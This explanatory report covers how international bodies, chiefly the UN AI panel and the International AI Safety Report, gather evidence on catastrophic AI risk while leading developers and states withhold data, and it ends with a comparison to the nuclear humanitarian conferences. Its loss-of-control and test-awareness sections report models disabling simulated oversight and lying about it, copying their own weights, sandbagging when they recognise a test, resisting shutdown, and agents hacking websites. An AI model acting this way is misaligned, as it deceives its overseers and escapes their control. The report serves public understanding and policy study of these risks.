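# International evidence-gathering on catastrophic AI risk without the leading developers

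## Who is missing from international work on AI risk, and in what sense?

Governments and international organisations have begun to gather evidence on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as they did earlier for climate change. They do this through a series of AI summits, an expert review called the International AI Safety Report and, since 2026, a panel of 40 experts at the United Nations (UN). A few companies, almost all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems and hold most of the evidence on how those systems behave. These companies do not share all of that evidence, and their home governments do not always support the international bodies that collect it.

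These bodies are most concerned about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. The harm could come from misuse, as when someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from loss of human control, if an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its preliminary report that capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Most of the worry is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. The leading developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

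A shared factual record is a set of published findings about a risk that many governments can cite as common ground, whatever policy they prefer. Two governments that disagree about whether to license AI companies may still both accept that a certain model can find flaws in banking software. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, said at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) that the panel exists to provide "a shared authoritative account of what AI means for humanity".

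Such a record can rest on a scientific assessment or a fact-finding inquiry. In a scientific assessment, experts review existing research and set out what the field agrees on, disputes and does not know. In a fact-finding inquiry, investigators collect new evidence about particular events or conduct and judge it by a stated standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be to support a finding. The UN panel does only scientific assessment. It will synthesise and analyse existing research, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

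A company's absence hampers an inquiry more than an assessment. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Experts writing an assessment could cite whatever OpenAI and others had published about the episode, but investigators running an inquiry would want the system logs and internal messages, which they would have to get from OpenAI.

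### How few actors hold the evidence

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, the large groups of chips that developers use to train and run models. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published these figures in July 2026.

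The cluster figures cover only the clusters that researchers know about, and the model counts cover "notable" models, a broader category than "frontier" models. The counts probably make frontier development look more spread out than it is, since the panel also concluded that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models. Some of the supply chain does lie elsewhere. ASML in Europe has 80% or more of the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia has 80% or more of the market for making those chips.

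For evidence-gathering, where the chips are matters less than who makes the decisions. The panel noted that private firms make many choices about training data, safeguards and release internally. A body could enlist 191 of the UN's 193 member states and still learn little about how companies build and test most frontier models.

### Four forms of non-participation

"Non-participation" can mean staying out of a body, refusing to endorse its findings, withholding data from it, or denying its investigators access. A government or company may do one of these without the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

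China was "all but absent" from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to TIME. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, which may explain part of the absence. China still endorsed the summit's closing declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, so a country's absence from a summit does not necessarily mean that it rejects the declaration.

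Vice President J.D. Vance spoke at the 2025 Paris summit, but the United States did not join the summit's statement. The clearest American refusal to endorse findings, as opposed to a political declaration, was its decision not to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

It is mainly companies that withhold data. The UN panel found that some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also design most of the methods for testing the safety of their own models. The information that reaches the public may be accurate but selective, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the developer left out.

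A company can publish a good deal of data without giving outsiders the access they need to check it. Outsiders usually have black-box access to a closed model, meaning they can use it and see its outputs, but not its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), its internal workings or its training. This rules out some of the more promising tests, such as training a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. The panel pointed out that independent experts can check such a tool on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as the first outside evaluator to work within the company. In September 2026 it was still working out what evaluators would be able to see.

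Many countries are missing for a different reason. The panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Most governments would lack the staff to assess a frontier model even if a developer offered them one. Their absence makes it harder to call a record shared, but they are not withholding evidence about frontier models.

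### The United States and China at the United Nations

The United States did not block the creation of the UN panel, but it voted against appointing the panel's members. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, which means that no state forced a vote. When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

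The panel still has two American members, the most its rules allow from any one nationality: Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. *Diversity of Thought and Experience* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) counted nine members working in the United States.

The United States also sent a speaker to Geneva in July 2026, when the panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the US participation as "at the working level", below the rank of minister.

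The American government does not object to testing as such, either. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Tanner and colleagues also report. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. So evidence about American models does reach a public authority, but that authority is national and decides for itself what to pass on.

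China voted for the UN panel and has two nationals on it: Song Haitao, who leads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. In the February debate, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less technology, as a core issue. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The UN panel reviews existing research and has no power to demand data, so China's support for it does not commit any Chinese company to disclose anything about its models.

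### Company employees on the panel

The leading developers have no seats on the UN panel as companies, but some of their employees do. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. No member has a listed post at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That might reflect a decision by those companies, a lack of applicants from them or the UN's selection, in which the Secretary-General picked 40 people from more than 2,600 applications.

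All members serve in a personal capacity. Barral can share what she knows about how a frontier laboratory works, but she does not speak for Google DeepMind, and her seat gives the panel no right to the company's files. Her seat still exposes the panel to suspicion of industry influence. Members must disclose their interests to the UN. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objected that the panel's first report did not publish these disclosures, but added that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

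Company leaders appear more often at political meetings. France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to the G7 summit in June 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google joined a commission on access to AI that a UN agency launched the following month. Neither the summit nor the commission required them to submit evidence about their models for review.

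### The American objections

At the February vote, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to Newsday (2026), she also said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

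About a week later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the broader case at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, and he accused international forums, including the Global Dialogue, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". His argument was partly economic, that a focus on speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also said that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ from place to place. In November 2026, President Donald Trump similarly told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management (Hürriyet Daily News).

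Most of the American case is aimed at regulation, but the UN panel sets no rules and recommends no policies, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Still, the same resolution created both the panel and the Global Dialogue, and the panel reports to the Dialogue every year. A government that wants the UN kept out of AI governance therefore has some reason to distrust the panel that supplies the UN's evidence.

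The complaint about selection also has some merit. The UN held an open call and published its criteria, but the Secretary-General put forward exactly 40 names for 40 seats and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Washington is also not alone in worrying about the influence of other governments. Ukraine, which supports the panel, abstained because of Neznamov's ties to Russian state institutions. The European Union objected alongside the United States when a UN committee voted in late November 2026 on a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, a far narrower margin than in the vote on the panel.

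The United States has left some room for international cooperation on gathering evidence. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June that the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though he said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

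### Why developers withhold data

The first concerns developers raise about outside evaluation are commercial. In October 2026, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, described talks between AI companies and the outside evaluators who test their models. According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could carry its methods to a rival. The safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed in one laboratory from working in another at the same time.

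Security is the other main reason, and it is a serious one for model weights because nobody can recall them once they are released. The UN panel also warned that others can retrain a released model for malicious purposes. The argument is much weaker for test results, which a company can usually summarise without giving anyone a dangerous tool. Keeping test questions secret can also be justified, because a model that was trained on the answers will score well without having the skill.

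Accounts differ on how much the companies intend to hold back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, and that by 8 October Anthropic's stance appeared to have shifted. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

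Those talks concern firms that the developers choose and bind by contract. An international panel would be asking for more, because its members do not answer to any developer and include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company such as Anthropic would be showing its confidential results to people who work for its competitors. Redaction does not fully solve this, because the details a company considers commercially valuable can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge how dangerous a model is.

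## What do the existing international assessments establish, and what could they not see?

Two international assessments cover the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a project governments launched in 2023, came out in February 2026, and the UN panel published its preliminary report that July. Both groups of experts concluded that AI models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, that attackers already use AI in cyber operations, and that nobody can yet say how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon. They reviewed what others had published, and for some of the gravest risks they had to rely on publications from the companies whose models they were assessing. Neither group ran its own tests or had a right to see companies' files.

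### How the two groups work

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 |
| Writers | 40 members with three-year terms | A team of over 30 under a chair, Yoshua Bengio |
| Control of the text | The members, by broad consensus | The chair and the writing team |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members, do not approve the findings | 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers |
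| Role of companies | Some employees are members in a personal capacity | 18 companies commented on the 2026 draft |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| Latest evidence | May 2026 | November 2025 |

Besides its yearly report, the panel can issue shorter thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally, according to the United Nations. None of these powers lets it require a company or government to provide data.

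The open call for members ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew applicants from more than 140 countries. The UN looked for expertise as well as a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and 19 of the 40 members chosen are women. The UN's office for digital technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other support. Critics such as Tucker and colleagues want firmer proof that the panel is independent.

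The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026. At the United Nations launch briefing on 1 July, Maria Ressa said that they had written the text in only about a month and a half, and she described the result as "the minimum we all agree on". In the printed disclaimer, however, the members affirm only a broad consensus, and none of them has to endorse every point. A government can therefore cite a statement as the panel's finding, but it cannot assume that all 40 members agree with it.

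The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a common evidence base on the most advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. The British government commissioned it and placed the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, its own body for testing advanced models, according to the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has final responsibility for the text. The governments' nominees give technical comments, and the writers decide which to adopt. No government can strike out a sentence, and nominating someone does not commit a country to any finding.

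Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that commented on the draft. The list includes no Chinese developer, although China's government nominated an adviser. The US government is not listed as having nominated one, even though the leading US companies took part.

The Safety Report goes much deeper into catastrophic risk than the UN panel's report. Its second edition has 1,451 references in 220 pages, according to BISI's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN report has 386, and these also support findings on other subjects, from crop forecasting to child safety.

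The two assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel's report cites the Safety Report for some of its central statements, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A claim that appears in both reports may therefore come from a single source.

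### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They set out three conditions for it: the systems can undermine human control, they tend to use that capability harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of capability. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models then switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own weights to a new server. Such experiments show what a model can do under pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do the same in ordinary use, where Bengio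 and colleagues found no consistent sign of these behaviours.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on the steps an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the others. Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, mainly because they failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. They also reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

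The UN panel used stronger language with less support. It wrote, without citing a source, that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more independence, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this. Elsewhere it described models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" and cited *AI deception*, a 2024 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues that is too old to cover the agents the panel was describing. The panel may well be right, since Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models undermined oversight, but a sceptical government would have to look there for the support. The panel's discussion of agents also leaves out the experts who find loss of control implausible, though its mandate includes recording scientific disagreement.

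Neither group could get the evidence needed to assess one route to loss of control. If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. The UN panel noted that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. It also cited RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which AI agents outperformed human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treated these results as a minimum because models have improved since. At the launch briefing, Bengio pointed out that companies use internal versions of their models that no one else has. Those are the models most likely to speed up AI research, and outsiders can measure only the released ones.

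### Where three claims come from

Outsiders can check some of these findings much better than others. The claim with the firmest independent support is that models can recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, in which case the tester learns little from the result. At the Safety Report's launch, Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", referring in part to early signs of this ability.

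Bengio and colleagues cite five sources for the finding that models can tell when they are being tested. Two are developers' documents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the report also draws on experiments by outside evaluators. It reprints passages from the reasoning OpenAI's o3 model produced during a task, which include questions about whether the task was a test and whether to underperform on purpose. OpenAI does not show o3's full reasoning to ordinary users, so evidence of this kind depends on the company's cooperation even when outsiders do the analysis. The UN panel relied instead on an outside study, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025).

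A government could accept the basic finding without trusting any developer. It would have more trouble finding out why models acquire this ability and whether training can prevent it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that research on those questions is at an early stage, and the only source they cite there is Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For cyberattacks, the evidence on what models can do is easier to check than the evidence on what attackers have done with them. The UN panel gave most of its space to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found many unknown software flaws within a few weeks of testing in 2026. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tools had run the affected code five million times without detecting it.

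The panel cites Anthropic's announcement for the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, and gives no separate source for the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. For Firefox, it also cites engineers at Mozilla, which makes the browser. They described how advanced models helped them make 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Much of this comes from the developer, but that matters less than usual because OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firefox are open-source programs. Anyone with the skill can inspect a flaw in them once their maintainers have fixed it. But the panel could not see how many attempts failed or how Anthropic chose its examples. The model's score of 83.1% on CyberGym, an academic test of how well a model can reproduce known flaws, is harder to confirm because few outsiders have access to the model.

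The claim that attackers already use AI rests more heavily on company data. Bengio and colleagues based their statement about malicious and state-associated groups on security analyses by AI companies. The UN panel cited Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that the company said it had disrupted. Companies are well placed to notice such misuse because they can see what customers ask their models to do. Outsiders, who cannot see those conversations, might find traces of an attack on a victim's computers, but they could rarely tell from those alone which model had helped or how much. They also cannot estimate how many attacks the companies missed, or noticed but did not report.

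Biological misuse has the weakest public evidence of the three. The main finding in the Safety Report is that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is good evidence that the companies were worried, but much weaker evidence of the danger itself, since a poor test could also fail to rule out the risk. Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but an attacker would also need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much of a barrier these still are.

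The UN panel listed biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It did not name the studies there. Its source for an earlier mention of biological threats was an October 2025 interim update to the Safety Report. The Safety Report's headline finding traces back to the developers' own tests.

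The companies could improve this evidence without publishing dangerous details. They could disclose how many people took part in a test, what help the comparison group had and how large the difference between the groups was. Without such figures, an international panel cannot tell whether a company is taking a narrow precaution or giving a serious warning.

### The American refusal to back the 2026 edition

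The US Department of Commerce was named on the first edition of the Safety Report, in January 2025. The advisory panel for the second edition has no American nominee. Bengio said the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The US government gave no public reason for its decision. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international commitments. American officials' objections to the UN panel apply poorly to the Safety Report, which is not a UN project and makes no policy recommendations.

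Unlike the first edition, the second covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio said the change came out of a long consultation and was meant to complement the UN panel's broader work. No public evidence connects it to the American decision. It was not much of a concession to Washington, because it focused the report on the kind of risk that Michael Kratsios dismissed as speculative later the same month.

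American evidence is not missing from the report either. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, helped write it, and American companies commented on it. Bengio and colleagues cite documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as research by NIST, the US government's standards agency, on how AI agents can be hijacked. Because the report reviews published research, a government's signature would not normally add new data. The earlier drafts are not public, so readers cannot tell whether American comments changed any wording.

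A government that accepts a finding in 2025 finds it awkward to dispute the same finding in 2026. By refusing to endorse the Safety Report, the United States avoided that constraint, and other governments can no longer cite the report to American officials as something their own administration has endorsed.

### What the military exclusion removes

The General Assembly limited the UN panel to "the non-military domain", so the panel left out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that is a military matter. Its evidence gap on biological misuse therefore concerns only non-state actors. The record excludes government weapons programmes, which would have the laboratories, money and trained staff that a lone attacker lacks.

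Military and non-military risks are hard to separate for cyberattacks, because armed forces and criminals can exploit the same software flaw. The panel could report that Mythos found a way to take full control of a Linux computer, but it could not ask whether any military had used such a model to attack another country's power grid, or what safeguards had applied.

The exclusion also weakens the record on loss of control. One of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out is that people deploy a system where it has the opportunity to cause great harm. Military networks and weapons are obvious places to look for such deployments, but the panel is not allowed to examine them. The Safety Report discusses state-associated hackers, but none of its chapters deals with military AI. A government that reads both reports will therefore learn almost nothing about how armed forces use frontier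 models.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say that governments face an "evidence dilemma", a term the UN panel took from the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of delay, writing that policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but that by the time it exists it might be too late to make them.

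The difference in emphasis could matter to a government wary of regulation. The Safety Report's version gives it a reason to hold back as well as to act, while the panel's version is mostly an argument against waiting. Ressa came closer to the Safety Report at the launch briefing, saying that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without any.

Part of the delay comes from the time research takes. Bengio gave the example of studies on jobs, which take one or two years while the technology keeps changing. More cooperation from developers would shorten this delay but could not remove it.

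Secrecy accounts for another part of what the assessments could not see. Companies test models before release, so they can have evidence of a model's dangers for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. After release, only developers can watch how their models perform in everyday use, as Ressa told the United Nations briefing. The UN panel could discuss Mythos because Anthropic had published its results on 7 April 2026, less than three months before the panel's report came out. If Anthropic had kept the model and the results to itself, the panel would probably have had nothing to cite, even though the risk would have been the same.

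The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It discussed several remedies, including continuing to measure systems after release through incident reports and summaries of how people use them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already run databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These methods suit frequent, visible harms such as fraud, but they offer much less warning of a catastrophe, because the first clear incident could be the catastrophe itself.

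### How old the evidence is

The Safety Report covers research published before December 2025, and the UN panel's figures run to May 2026. The panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that rate has held, agents at the end of 2026 can complete tasks three to eight times as long as those the Safety Report describes. The Safety Report's judgement that AI systems could not work independently for long enough to escape control applies to models that developers have since replaced.

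Both groups can publish between annual reports. Bengio's team issued two interim updates in the year before the second edition because the technology had changed so much. The UN panel can produce thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. The likely subjects it named include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and uses of AI in space, the courts and finance. The panel did not name loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons, though it left the list open.

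Neither the panel's *Preliminary Report* nor the second edition of the Safety Report, which still seems to be the latest, covers the website break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appears to have published no thematic brief by early December 2026. Its next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page. Unless the panel issues a brief sooner, governments will have to wait until 2027 for any findings from it on the break-ins.

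## What happened when powerful states stayed out of earlier scientific processes?

International bodies have gathered evidence without powerful states before. In 2013 the five main nuclear powers declined to attend a conference in Oslo on how nuclear weapons affect people. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. In both cases the remaining states carried on and could find most of the evidence they needed. The organisers of the nuclear conferences found it harder to persuade the absent states that they were establishing facts rather than building a case for a ban.

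### Who came to the nuclear conferences

The conferences grew out of a 2010 statement in which the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including its nuclear-armed members, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Norway, a NATO member, then invited governments to Oslo for what its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, presented as a discussion of the facts.

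The first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, held in Oslo in March 2013, drew 127 states. Mexico hosted a second in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states, and Austria a third in Vienna that December, with 158. The Red Cross, UN agencies and campaigners also took part. The attendance figures come from the chairs' summaries in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The nine nuclear-armed states behaved very differently from one another, both at the conferences and in a 2024 UN committee vote on whether to study the effects of nuclear war.

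| State | Oslo, 2013 | Nayarit, 2014 | Vienna, 2014 | Vote on a UN study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Absent | Absent | Attended | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | Absent | Absent | Attended | Against |
| China | Absent | Absent | Unofficial representative | For |
| France | Absent | Absent | Absent | Against |
| Russia | Absent | Absent | Absent | Against |
| India | Attended | Attended | Attended | Abstained |
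| Pakistan | Attended | Attended | Attended | Abstained |
| Israel | Absent | Absent | Absent | Abstained |
| North Korea | Absent | Absent | Absent | Abstained |

The first five states in the table, which the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, did not dispute that the consequences of using nuclear weapons would be terrible. They jointly explained that they missed Oslo because it would "divert discussion away from practical steps to create conditions for further nuclear weapons reductions". UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, described this as their key criticism. The Arms Control Association's *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* reports that Joanne Adamson, Britain's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, added that a ban, which some participants in Oslo wanted, was not the right way forward.

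*On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) gives the fullest account of American thinking, based on interviews with officials who had served under President Barack Obama. Williams is a nuclear policy specialist who attended all three conferences and is critical of them. Her publisher is a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Some officials wanted to take part whenever governments discussed nuclear weapons. Some in the Defense Department saw no point in going, because "everyone knows nuclear weapons would have horrific effects".

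Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the Vienna conference, wrote in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (2021) that the nuclear powers boycotted the conferences that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The officials Williams interviewed rejected the word "boycott", partly because "nobody cared enough" to coordinate one. But there was some coordination, at least over Oslo. The five issued a joint statement about that conference, and emails released under Britain's freedom of information law show that Britain's decision depended on whether the other four would attend, the European Leadership Network reported.

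The United States was absent from Nayarit for a more ordinary reason, if the officials remember correctly. The State Department offered to send an expert on responding to nuclear incidents, but Mexico published the agenda without taking up the offer. The United States attended Vienna after Austria gave assurances that the conference was a factual exercise and that the summary would treat all views equally. There the American delegation acknowledged the harm done by nuclear testing but said it opposed a ban.

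### What evidence the conferences heard

Relief agencies gave the least disputed evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had firsthand findings from doctors it sent to Hiroshima in 1945. A nuclear explosion destroys hospitals and kills medical staff, and radiation then keeps rescuers out. The ICRC wrote that, in most countries, nobody could help a large share of the survivors immediately after an explosion without putting rescuers at risk.

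All three chairs adopted this finding, but with different degrees of certainty. The chair in Oslo wrote that it "might not be possible" to build the capacity to respond. The Mexican chair wrote that it would not be possible. The Austrian summary described this capacity as "unlikely ever to exist", and added that preparation could still help after a terrorist attack with an improvised device. None of the summaries explains why the wording changed.

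The evidence on climate and famine came from computer models. Since 2007, researchers had been calculating what would happen if India and Pakistan exploded about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. Soot from the burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and would block sunlight and shorten growing seasons around the world. Ira Helfand, an American physician, estimated in 2013 that the resulting loss of food would put two billion people at risk of starvation. These findings were the most important scientific argument for treating nuclear war as every country's problem, because they meant that even a war between two states with small arsenals could cause hunger on other continents.

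The result depends heavily on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, calculated that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere and that the cooling would be much smaller. The earlier modellers disputed their assumptions about how much material would burn. The conferences' organisers could not have reported this later exchange, but they also had no procedure for rating confidence in a model.

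Other speakers discussed how a nuclear explosion might happen by mistake. The American journalist Eric Schlosser, who spoke in Vienna, had written a history of accidents with American weapons, including the 1980 explosion of a missile in its silo in Arkansas. The missile's warhead did not detonate. A 2014 study from Chatham House, a London research institute, collected cases in which states had come close to using nuclear weapons because of false alarms or misunderstandings. Williams, who later criticized where the conferences led, was one of its four authors.

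These histories show that accidents and false alarms happened, but they do not provide a probability. An optimist can read the same cases as proof that the safeguards worked. The chairs in Nayarit and Vienna nevertheless stated that the risk was growing, citing cyberattacks, high levels of alert and the spread of weapons to more countries. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but they do not measure the risk.

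Survivors also testified. At Nayarit, Toshiki Fujimori described what his father saw in Hiroshima the day after the bombing, including the bodies of schoolgirls along the river. Sue Coleman-Haseldine told the Vienna conference about the "black mist" that Aboriginal communities in Australia remember from British tests. Such testimony is direct evidence of what people went through, but weaker evidence of what caused an illness decades later. It also brought in communities that nuclear diplomacy had mostly ignored.

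The record went further than the scientific evidence on one medical question. The Nayarit summary lists "future hereditary pathologies" among the effects of radiation, and a speaker in Oslo said that 70% of the victims of nuclear testing were children or grandchildren of people exposed to fallout. Animal experiments show that radiation can cause inherited damage, but long-running studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not found a clear increase in inherited disease. The chair was summarising two days of talks and did not have to set out that disagreement, which a scientific assessment would have had to do.

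### How much of it was new

The Austrian government wrote after the Vienna conference that the consequences of a nuclear explosion were "significantly graver than it was understood in the past". American sceptics had said there was nothing new to learn, and each side was right about part of the evidence.

Blast, burns and radiation sickness had long been known, as had the idea that smoke from nuclear war could cool the planet, which the UN had studied in 1988. Even the 80 states that issued a joint statement in April 2013 wrote that the humanitarian consequences had "been known since nuclear weapons were first developed", though they complained that diplomats had ignored these consequences.

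The newer research concerned smaller wars and accidents. The famine estimates, Schlosser's book and the Chatham House study had all appeared in the preceding few years, and UNIDIR had recently examined how the UN's relief system would cope with a nuclear explosion. For the Vienna conference, researchers used past weather records to simulate a single 200-kiloton explosion at a military base in Europe. They found that fallout would spread over large parts of the continent within days.

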